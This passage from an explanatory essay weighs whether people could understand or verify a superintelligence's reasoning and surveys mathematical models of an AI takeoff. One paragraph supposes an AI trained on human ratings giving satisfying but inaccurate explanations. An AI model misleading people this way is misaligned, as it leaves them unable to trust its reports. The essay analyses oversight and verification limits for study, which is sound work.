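This evidence is inconclusive because people who are stuck on a question can't tell whether it is a mystery or an unsolved problem. In 1790 Immanuel Kant thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws without appealing to purpose. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 69 years later. Chomsky's general argument is harder to dismiss, because it would be surprising if evolution had produced a mind that could understand everything. But it doesn't identify which truths people can't understand, and those truths may be irrelevant to any decision that people want a machine's help with.

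### What the claim needs

To conclude that a superintelligence could not explain itself to people on matters they care about, even with unlimited time, someone has to accept all of these premises:

- Unenhanced human minds are closed to some facts or options, whatever teacher or notation they have.
- Machines can become the better kind of mind that grasps them, which extra speed and extra copies don't guarantee.
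- Those facts or options matter to what people want from the machine.
- No simplified account in human concepts would tell people enough to choose well.
- People's own minds stay roughly as they are now. Conitzer assumes this explicitly, while Kurzweil expects the opposite.

The claim that people couldn't check the machine's conclusions also assumes they have no way to test the results. Conitzer's ants could never understand an antifungal, but a colony that received one would survive. None of these arguments supports the claim that people and a superintelligence couldn't exchange any meaningful messages. Even in Conitzer's story, the humans can tell the ants where to find food.

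## The case that the gap would stay bridgeable

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, argues that nothing is permanently beyond human understanding. Other critics accept that machines may know things people never will, but expect people to understand enough of what machines know, or at least to be able to check it. These arguments concern only communication, so they could all hold even if AI improves explosively and leaves people far behind.

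### Universal explainers

Washing machines once had circuits that could only run a washing machine. Now they have general-purpose chips, because programming a cheap chip costs less than designing a special circuit. Deutsch uses this example in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Such a chip is a universal computer, an idea Alan Turing worked out in 1936. It can imitate any other computer by following a description of it step by step, so an old laptop with enough time and memory can do every calculation that the fastest supercomputer can.

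Deutsch applies this to minds in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He holds that all thinking is computation and that the brain can carry out the basic operations of a universal computer. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", where an AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine that thinks as generally as a person. Brains and AGIs would differ only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to increase their own. He therefore rejects the fear that people would be like insects to such a machine.

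The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that opens the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He wrote that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can help them, as pencil and paper always have. If more speed and memory wouldn't help, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

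This is unfair to Rees, who could hold that every fact has a natural explanation and still doubt that humans can understand every explanation. Deutsch gives a better answer in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. Suppose grasping some idea requires a piece of brain that people lack. That piece would work by sending electrical signals and changing chemical levels. An artificial device could calculate the same signals and do the same job, so a person fitted with one could grasp the idea too.

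Deutsch also argues that a superintelligence's program could not use a higher method of creating knowledge than the brain's program does. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believes that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, and that anything that thinks must do the same. He adds that early humans had this ability for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because they used it to copy their elders faithfully. A group that has achieved very little may therefore still be able to understand a great deal.

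*Are Human Brains Universal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument by comparing minds to two kinds of computer. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. It can't check whether every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing one if the brackets can be nested to any depth, because it eventually runs out of states for counting them. A Turing machine can, because it has unlimited memory. Nobody has found a computer, however fast, that can solve a problem a Turing machine can't. The post suggests that chimpanzees are like the automaton, people are like the Turing machine, and a superintelligence would be like a faster Turing machine.

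People have built aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees never could. The writer can't think of anything equally useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation couldn't, even if it had until the end of the universe. But a civilisation can solve a problem that no single member fully understands. The writer also concedes that a machine with a larger working memory might learn ideas too big to fit in any human brain.

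### Six hundred million years for one second

Pinker replied to Deutsch that a universal computer can do everything only if it has unlimited time and computing power. He was talking about how engineers might build an AGI, but the same applies to a person trying to follow an AGI's reasoning. Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A person doing one calculation per second by hand would need more than 600 million years to reproduce one second of thought.

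This person might still have understood nothing at the end. A commenter in the thread on universal explainers gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become too large to write down. With an endless notebook and endless time, the person could compute one of these values by following the rules, but would have no sense of what it meant. Another commenter discusses a remark by Einstein that Deutsch likes to quote, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If most of the reasoning is done on paper, the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together, and the person alone may have very little of it.

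Deutsch's view of apes implies that universal hardware does not guarantee universal understanding. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, an ape has nearly the right hardware, yet no teacher can explain quantum theory to one. The important difference must be in the program, and nobody has proved that the human program can reach every explanation. Deutsch thinks humans gained explanation, consciousness and related abilities in one jump, but he calls this a tentative assumption.

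Patel asked Deutsch whether his theory applied to everyone. By Patel's figures, between 21% and 24% of American adults can't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with serious brain damage, though some would first have to absorb a whole culture of logic and mathematics. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel pointed to evidence that genes account for much of the variation in IQ, but Deutsch thought this evidence might have other explanations.

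Even if Deutsch is right that people could in principle understand whatever a superintelligence does, they may never make the effort, so we can infer little about what they will understand. His argument also relies on people adding speed and memory to their minds, much as Kurzweil expects them to. Without those additions, a minister with a week to decide on a machine's advice would not be helped by being able to understand it in principle.

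Deutsch's argument about guessing and criticising applies only to machines that think as people do, and he doubts that current AI systems think at all. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he believes human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, which differs from turning prompts into output. A system could become very powerful without meeting his definition of a person, and his theory gives no reason to expect people to find its methods familiar.

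### A leap that can happen only once

Rees and Urban both assume that a machine could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that this comparison is false because people got ahead through symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have neither, although Vinding says they beat people at some tests of working memory. He calls the differences in language and technology "zero-to-one", meaning that a species can go from no physics to some physics only once. Astronomers already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only make the predictions slightly better.

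Vinding quotes Robin Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson thinks goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they already have sciences of mind that apply to minds very different from their own.

The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, tests this on the extreme case of a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star and powered by its energy. Physics limits how much computing it could do, and the speed of light limits how fast it could communicate with others. If one surrounded the Sun and another the nearest star, a reply would take at least about eight and a half years. Naam adds that programs inside such a computer would compete for its finite resources, so game theory and evolutionary theory would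 still apply.

Naam's examples all concern what people could know about the machine from outside, much as a visitor can work out how many books a library holds without being able to read any of them. They count against the claim that people could predict nothing about a superintelligence, but they don't show that anyone could follow its reasoning.

Vinding is more persuasive about when the leap happened. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential as people today to learn science and mathematics, but no culture that taught these subjects. Most of the gap between them and a modern physicist came from culture, not from changes in the brain. If so, teaching can bridge an enormous gap in knowledge, provided the learner has language and can think abstractly. How far that helps people depends on how much of a machine's lead comes from knowledge and how much comes from a better kind of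 mind.

Vinding also disputes the picture in which the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating, 2882, is nearly 2,600 points above a typical beginner's but only about 700 below an estimate of perfect play. By this measure, people differ from one another far more than the best of them differs from a perfect machine. Yet a beginner can ask Carlsen why he moved a bishop and learn something from the answer. The comparison is suggestive at best, because moves needn't be equally easy to explain across equal differences in rating. A perfect player's only reason for a move might be an enormous calculation.

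The most serious reply to Vinding is that a different leap might still be possible. He shows that the first invention of language can't be repeated, but not that language and cumulative technology were the last abilities of their kind. Before language existed, no animal could have noticed that it was missing, and we might be just as unable to notice an ability we lack.

*Are Human Brains Universal?* argues that people should at least be able to describe any problem that is permanently beyond them. They can already describe many problems they can't solve, and their languages seem able to describe almost anything. But a chimpanzee doesn't see quantum theory as an unsolved problem, because it lacks the concepts to pose the question, and people might likewise be unable to pose some questions.

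The same post names one candidate for a new leap. A single machine might run many lines of thought at once, like a team working on one problem, except that its parts could share complex ideas directly, without the loss of detail that comes from putting them into words. The writer thinks this might let it use abstractions that a mind with one line of thought couldn't handle with any reasonable amount of computation. People might then be unable to follow much of its reasoning, but the machine could still use the language it shares with them, so the new leap wouldn't end all communication.

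### Choosing words for the listener

Urban's machine spends years trying to teach people and fails. He attributes the failure to the listener, but how much a listener learns also depends on the speaker. A parent can tell a three-year-old why the shop is shut without mentioning employment law. A good teacher works out what a pupil already believes, finds the mistake and chooses an example that corrects it. A superintelligence would by definition be better at this than any human teacher, and it might test thousands of explanations on a simulated pupil before teaching a real one.

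A superintelligence could also invent better notation. Multiplying XLVII by XXIX in Roman numerals is hard, but most ten-year-olds can multiply 47 by 29 on paper. Mathematicians have repeatedly made difficult ideas easier this way, and nobody knows how much further this could go.

Unlike people and ants, people and present AI systems also start with a language in common, because developers train the systems on human writing. But Pinker points out that children learn to talk in about three years by guessing what the speakers around them intend, whereas a language model finds statistical patterns in an amount of text that he compares to 30,000 years of experience. The model can therefore give an answer in fluent human language without having reached it the way a person would.

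A commenter on Deutsch's argument doesn't think he could explain to his kindergarten self, even with the right words, what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, means for semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols but would have had no idea why he was doing it. In early high school, he could probably have followed the explanation with some effort. The difference was about ten years of growth and education, and an adult who asks a machine for an explanation may not have that long.

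A speaker can always simplify, but a simple account may convince people without being true to the reasoning behind it. Schoolchildren often learn that an atom is like a tiny solar system, with electrons orbiting the nucleus. The picture is clear and easy to remember but badly wrong, because under the physics of Newton and Maxwell an orbiting electron would lose its energy and fall into the nucleus in a tiny fraction of a second. The children think they understand atoms, and they can't tell from the explanation that they don't.

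A machine that could predict exactly which explanation a person would understand could also predict which one that person would believe. It could mislead people without intending to. If its developers trained it to give explanations that people rated highly, it would learn to give satisfying ones, which would differ from accurate ones wherever the truth was complicated.

People have some defence against this. Someone who understands a faithful explanation can use it to work out things the machine hasn't mentioned, then check whether they are true. The solar-system picture would soon fail such a test. But the test takes expertise and time, and it's possible only when people can measure or calculate something for themselves.

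### Convinced without understanding

Ann tells Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of her two balls is red and the other green. They look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Ann will be right every time if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers Ben has an excellent reason to believe her, though he still can't see the difference.

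Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A *verifier* with limited powers questions a much more powerful *prover* without having to trust it. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true answer, while a dishonest one, however clever, must have almost no chance of convincing it of a false answer.

In 1990, building on work by several colleagues, the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved how far this method can reach. He showed that two sets of problems, called IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers an unlimited prover can prove to a verifier who has only a reasonable amount of time. PSPACE contains those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) These problems include who wins a board game with perfect play, as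 long as the rules limit the number of moves. So an unlimited prover could convince a person with an ordinary computer that White can force a win, even if there were far too many possible games to check.

The proof turns such a question into a long sum, and a tiny example shows how the verifier catches a lie. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2x + y + xy,

and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the total is 7. Suppose the prover claims that it is 8. The verifier asks for a formula in x alone that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is 5x + 1, which gives 1 and 6 when x is 0 and 1. Those add up to 7, so the liar has to send something else, such as 6x + 1, which gives 1 and 7.

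The verifier now picks a random number for x, say 10. According to the false formula, g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 61, but the verifier adds the two actual values, 20 and 31, and gets 51. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, the liar has at most one chance in a million of going undetected.

In a longer sum, the verifier repeats this for each variable and evaluates the original formula only once, at the end. A sum over 60 variables has about 10¹⁸ terms. A machine that added that many terms a second would finish in just over a second, and a verifier could then check the total in 60 rounds. With 100 variables, the same machine would need about 40,000 years to add the terms one by one. Shamir's prover has unlimited computing power, which no superintelligence would have, so a real machine could use this method only for problems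 it could solve.

The theorem is good evidence against the claim that nobody could check the work of a much more capable mind. But a person who has checked that White can force a win may not know why any particular move is good. If the rules changed slightly, the result would be useless, whereas someone who understood the winning strategy might be able to adapt it.

The verifier needs an exact statement of the problem, and few of the questions people would want to ask a superintelligence can be stated that way. Nobody can write an exact statement of "would this tax reform make people better off?" Economists could build a model and ask the machine to prove something about it, but the proof would only show what followed from the model, not that the model had left out tax evasion.

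People can check some other answers by trying them out. Doctors can run a trial of a drug without understanding how it works. But a three-year trial can't detect a harm that takes thirty years to appear, and people can't safely test a decision they can't reverse.

### No single gap

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. So, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, they reject the assumption, often made on both sides, that intelligence is one quantity in which machines pass people and keep improving.

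Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 2 at judging people, while a person scores 5 and 7. If both abilities count equally, the person has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If mathematics counts double, the machine does, 6.7 to 5.7, and neither weighting is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a school arithmetic problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on one day, 58 on the next and twice the first day's number on the third, and five of the last batch are small. The total is 190 whatever their size, but in 2025 researchers from Apple found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. Newer models may well solve this problem, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel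 would expect them to fail in other surprising ways.

If they are right, there is no single gap that widens until communication breaks down. People might easily follow a machine's medical advice but get lost when it discussed mathematics. A machine could still be better than people at everything they cared about, and it would then be ahead however those abilities were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it much more likely that people will keep some advantages. But those advantages would help people understand a machine only if they were in the subject under discussion, since skill at plumbing wouldn't help anyone understand a proof.

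Strangeness could also make communication harder. People struggle to work out even what an octopus wants, though octopuses are not more intelligent than people by any ordinary measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI stranger still, because it shares neither human biology nor human evolution. They describe research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. These programs can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see, and they were responding consistently to patterns that people couldn't detect. It was already hard to follow how they classified pictures, even though they were narrow systems and far less capable than people overall.

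Their argument therefore refutes none of the five claims about losing touch, but it undermines the idea that all five would come true together once machines passed some level. The table shows how far each of the other arguments succeeds after considering the replies to it. "In principle" means the argument works only for people with unlimited time and memory.

| Claim | Universality | Language as a one-time leap | The speaker's skill | Checking |
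|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot predict what the system will do | Not defeated | Defeated only for broad physical and economic limits | Not defeated | Not defeated |
| People cannot follow its reasoning without help | Not defeated | Not defeated | Not defeated | Not defeated |
| Nobody can teach people its conclusions | Defeated in principle, if people are universal explainers | Weakened | Defeated where a simple account is also faithful | Not defeated |
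| People cannot check its conclusions | Defeated in principle, if people are universal explainers | Not defeated | Not defeated | Defeated for exact problems and testable results |
| People and the system cannot exchange meaningful messages | Defeated in principle | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |

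## How takeoff models describe the feedback loop

Researchers who model takeoff treat an intelligence explosion as conditional, whereas Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen. In most of their models, AI progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than research gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something the loop needs runs short.

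Takeoff models are mainly about the claim that AI progress will feed on itself. They also matter for the capability gap, because its size depends partly on how far the acceleration goes before something stops it.

### Slow by comparison

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for what he called a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. This is slow only compared with the view that superintelligence would arrive almost overnight.

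Christiano argued mainly that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one and can do much of the same work. An AI system that can do part of AI research will therefore be built before one that can take it over. The earlier system will already be improving AI, only more slowly, so the feedback loop will start gradually. He thought the best counterargument was that chimpanzees do no science even though their brains are much like ours. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers try hard to make weak AI systems useful.

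Events so far have come in the order he expected. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, although people still have to step in when the systems fail. The economy has not come close to doubling in four years, so the rest of his forecast has yet to be tested.

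Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a detailed model of a gradual takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), AI capabilities rise continuously as developers use more computation for training and find better algorithms. The research organisation Epoch AI programmed the model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own assumptions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the main result is that AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, so even a gradual takeoff can be over in about four years.

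The 2023 model included better chips, more spending and partial automation. Daniel Eth and Davidson studied a narrower case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether better software alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating if AI systems could do all AI research and the supply of chips stayed the same. Much of the later work focuses on software because the software feedback loop is the fastest. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while a better chip may need a new factory.

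### The race between effort and difficulty

The software models mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain how research produces economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, so if A triples, developers need a third as much computation to reach a given level of capability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.

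The exponent λ accounts for what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect, in which researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double their progress. If it is 0.6, doubling their number increases progress by only about 52%. The exponent β accounts for the fishing-out effect, in which researchers find the easiest ideas first. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A reduces the same researchers' yearly percentage improvement by about 24%.

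Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Labour has to grow to keep the rate steady, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as labour. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 1.5, every doubling of the research workforce leads in the long run to one and a half doublings of efficiency.

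Automation changes the equation because the workforce now depends on A. Let C be the computing power that runs the automated researchers. If AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L = C × A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth. Substituting for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

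If C stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of the workforce then more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the workforce again. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but the percentage growth rate falls over time.

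The notation varies between papers, because Ord uses r for the exponent p. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 in most of this literature and 1.2 in Ord's work. The two values are always on the same side of 1, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but putting one into a formula meant for the other gives the wrong dates.

### Two runs of the same equation

Two hypothetical cases show how much depends on r. In both, A is tripling every year when AI systems take over research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of this size for pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. Both cases use β = 0.4, but λ is 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other.

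With λ = 0.6, each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which raises output by 52%. After the 24% loss from ideas becoming harder to find, growth is still about 15% faster than before. With λ = 0.3, doubling the workforce raises output by only 23%, so after the same loss growth is about 7% slower. The table shows A as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years after automation | r = 1 (tripling every year) | r = 1.5 (λ = 0.6) | r = 0.75 (λ = 0.3) |
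|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 217 | 17 |
| 4 | 81 | about 38,000 | 38 |
| 5 | 243 | no value | 80 |

For the first year or so, an observer could hardly tell the cases apart. When r is 1.5, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 4.1 years. By then A has risen 100,000-fold and is doubling every 23 days. A becomes infinite at about 4.55 years, so the equation gives no value for year 5. When r is 0.75, the growth rate halves after nine years, by which time A has risen about a thousandfold.

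The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β and on the initial pace. Chan and colleagues do the same calculation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of very uncertain estimates. Their r is about 1.4, slightly lower than in the faster case above. But the difference between their exponents is 0.39, compared with 0.2 in that case, and they assume that A doubles in the first 4.5 months, so they get a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months.

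Starting from the present pace also leaves out a possible initial jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much of it as today's systems do. The companies now employ thousands. With a thousand times as much labour, and enough computing power for experiments, research would go about eight times as fast if λ were 0.3 and 63 times as fast if it were 0.6. At the eightfold speed, the case with r = 0.75 would achieve its thousandfold improvement in a little over a year instead of nine.

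Sceptics who show that r is below 1 show that the acceleration can't sustain itself, but they don't rule out an enormous burst of progress when automation arrives. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software as well as r, because all three affect how far AI gets. An r of 1.5 would produce little progress if software were already close to its limit.

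### A century of research in a year

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff comes from AI 2027, a scenario that describes month by month how superintelligence might arrive. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that someone builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. This AI system could do the programming for AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. They estimate how long people alone would take to reach each later milestone from there, with no increase in computing power for training. Then they estimate how many times faster the work would go with AI.

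| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI, at the start and end of the step | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

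All the times are medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that research gets harder, so that each step would take people about five times as long as the one before. But the speed-up grows by a factor of five to ten during each step, which is enough to offset the added difficulty. As a result, 118 years of human research fit into about one year.

The figure of 19 years assumes that the same proportional increase in total research always gives the same proportional gain in ability. Suppose it takes ten years of research to build an AI system that matches the company's median researcher, and another five to match its best. The total has grown by half, from 10 to 15 years. By definition, the next milestone is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, measured in ratios, so the total has to grow by half twice more. That takes it from 15 to almost 34 years, an increase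 of about 19.

The speed-up estimates have less evidence behind them. To estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied separate guesses for benefits such as better choice of experiments and fewer bugs. This gave a factor of 417, which they thought was too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Those two methods relied partly on informal surveys of AI researchers, some with fewer than ten respondents.

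Their estimates are correspondingly uncertain. The 80% range for how long human researchers would need to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of research would take five centuries. Their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and they published a new model to replace it. The original is still useful as an explicit list of what a one-year takeoff requires, but its precise dates suggest that people know more than they do.

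### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation with λ and β treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds. An AI system helps design its successor, developers train the successor, and only then can the successor help with the one after that. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

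This changes the mathematics more than one might expect. Take the equation dA/dt = A², starting with A = 1 and measuring time in years. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. Now suppose that each round takes a year and that the gain depends on the value of A at the start of the round:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This is still much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. That is true for any gain formula as long as rounds have a fixed length, because only finitely many rounds can finish before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

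For A to become infinite by a fixed date, the rounds themselves have to get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes, and Aₙ the level reached at the end of it. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

If the times for all the rounds add up to a finite total and A has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and by then A has passed every level. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so A can't have passed every level by then. If A has a ceiling, no number of rounds can raise it past that ceiling.

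Rounds that keep halving in length meet the time condition, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … of a year adds up to exactly one year. Solomonoff's ever-faster chips follow this pattern. But rounds can become arbitrarily short and still fail the condition. If they take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but the number is finite for any finite period.

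Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, yet A becomes infinite after about 101 years. Two processes can therefore look alike for a long time and end differently, and a process that starts slowly can become infinite while one that starts much faster never does.

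Ord concludes that nobody can tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will become infinite by some date, unless they already know what kind of equation it follows. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. Many people would still take the first three months as a sign of hyperbolic growth.

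As Ord acknowledges, probably nobody in the field expects A to become literally infinite, but a fixed generation time would also delay more ordinary predictions. Suppose that r = 1.5, improvements arrive every three months, and progress again starts at a threefold annual rate. After four years, A has risen about 1,400-fold instead of 38,000-fold. It passes 100,000 after a little more than five years instead of 4.1. The delay would be valuable to anyone trying to prepare, but the acceleration is still dramatic.

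Generation times probably can't shrink indefinitely. Replacing the most advanced method of printing chips would take decades, improving the main stage of training takes months, and changing the software tools around a model may take seconds. But the quickest loops can improve only a small part of the system. Chan and colleagues note that a leading company's training run can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs more efficient and could progressively speed them up. Ord accepts that this could greatly shorten generation times, but he expects them to stop shrinking at some point.

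If the rounds do reach a minimum length and each one improves A by a fixed percentage, Ord expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

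Suppose that each round improves A by half. If a round takes people a year, A grows by 50% a year. If machines can shorten a round to one month but no further, A grows about 130-fold a year. Growth stops accelerating in the third phase, but that is also when progress is fastest, so the end of acceleration would not mean that the intelligence explosion was over.

### Strengths that multiply and add

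The core model has one kind of automated labour and one feedback loop through it. Real AI research also needs experiments, data and money, which Cunningham and colleagues include by drawing each quantity as a point and each influence as an arrow. The strength of an arrow is called its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from rises by 1%.

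The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If several loops lead from A back to improvements in A, their strengths add. When the total is greater than 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for years of progress that happen in months or less.

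Both earlier cases fit this rule. In one loop, existing algorithms directly affect the search for new ones, with a strength of 1 − β, or 0.6. The other loop runs through the automated researchers. A 1% gain in efficiency gives 1% more labour, which raises output by λ%, so this loop has a strength of 1 × λ. The two strengths add up to p, which is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 in the faster case and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 in the slower one.

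Because elasticities multiply, one weak link can bring the total below 1. In the faster case, if 1% more efficiency raised useful research ability by only 0.5%, the loop through the researchers would have a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the total would drop to 0.9. The same would happen if the researchers were excellent but had too little computing power to test their ideas.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that *growth spurts* are likely, in which progress accelerates until the process that AI can't improve uses most of the computation. Another spurt could start if AI learned to improve that process too.

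Loops that run through the economy work in the opposite direction. An AI company with better systems earns more, buys more chips and data, and uses them to build even better systems. The simple sum no longer works, because chips and data accumulate as well as algorithms. Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues worked out the general condition for accelerating progress in a 2026 working paper on feedback loops in innovation networks. They put the strengths of all the connections into a matrix, and progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. Roughly, this number measures how strongly the quantities amplify one another when they all grow together.

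Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition to a sum of three terms, which must exceed 1. The numbers in this example are invented. The software term is the strength of the loop through automated researchers divided by β. In the slower case, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, the same as r. If 1% more capability brings a company 0.2% more revenue, and 1% more training chips and data raise capability by 1%, the second term is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If 1% more computing power for research also raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%, the third term is 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.15. The total is 1.1, so a software loop that would fade away by itself becomes part of a larger loop that accelerates.

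This supports the case for acceleration, but not for sudden acceleration. A company can't spend its extra revenue on chips that nobody has made yet, so the economic loops will usually take years to complete. Chan and colleagues also cite the 2026 working paper for the less obvious result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This counters the objection that a single bottleneck must stop the process. But the result depends on how quickly automation spreads to the remaining tasks, which is an input to the equations.

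### Kurzweil, Good and the current models

The table compares what each approach assumes.

| | Source of growth | Bottlenecks | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Each technology helps people build the next, and spending on computing keeps rising | Every method reaches a limit, but a new one replaces it in time | People merge with AI; physical limits matter only after this century |
| Good | A machine that is better than people at designing machines | None in the argument itself | Machines far beyond human intelligence, with no limit stated |
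| Current models | AI researchers who become more numerous or more capable as algorithms improve | Harder ideas, duplicated effort, scarce computing power and data, tasks AI can't do, and the length of each round | A plateau at the limits of software or hardware, whose height nobody knows |

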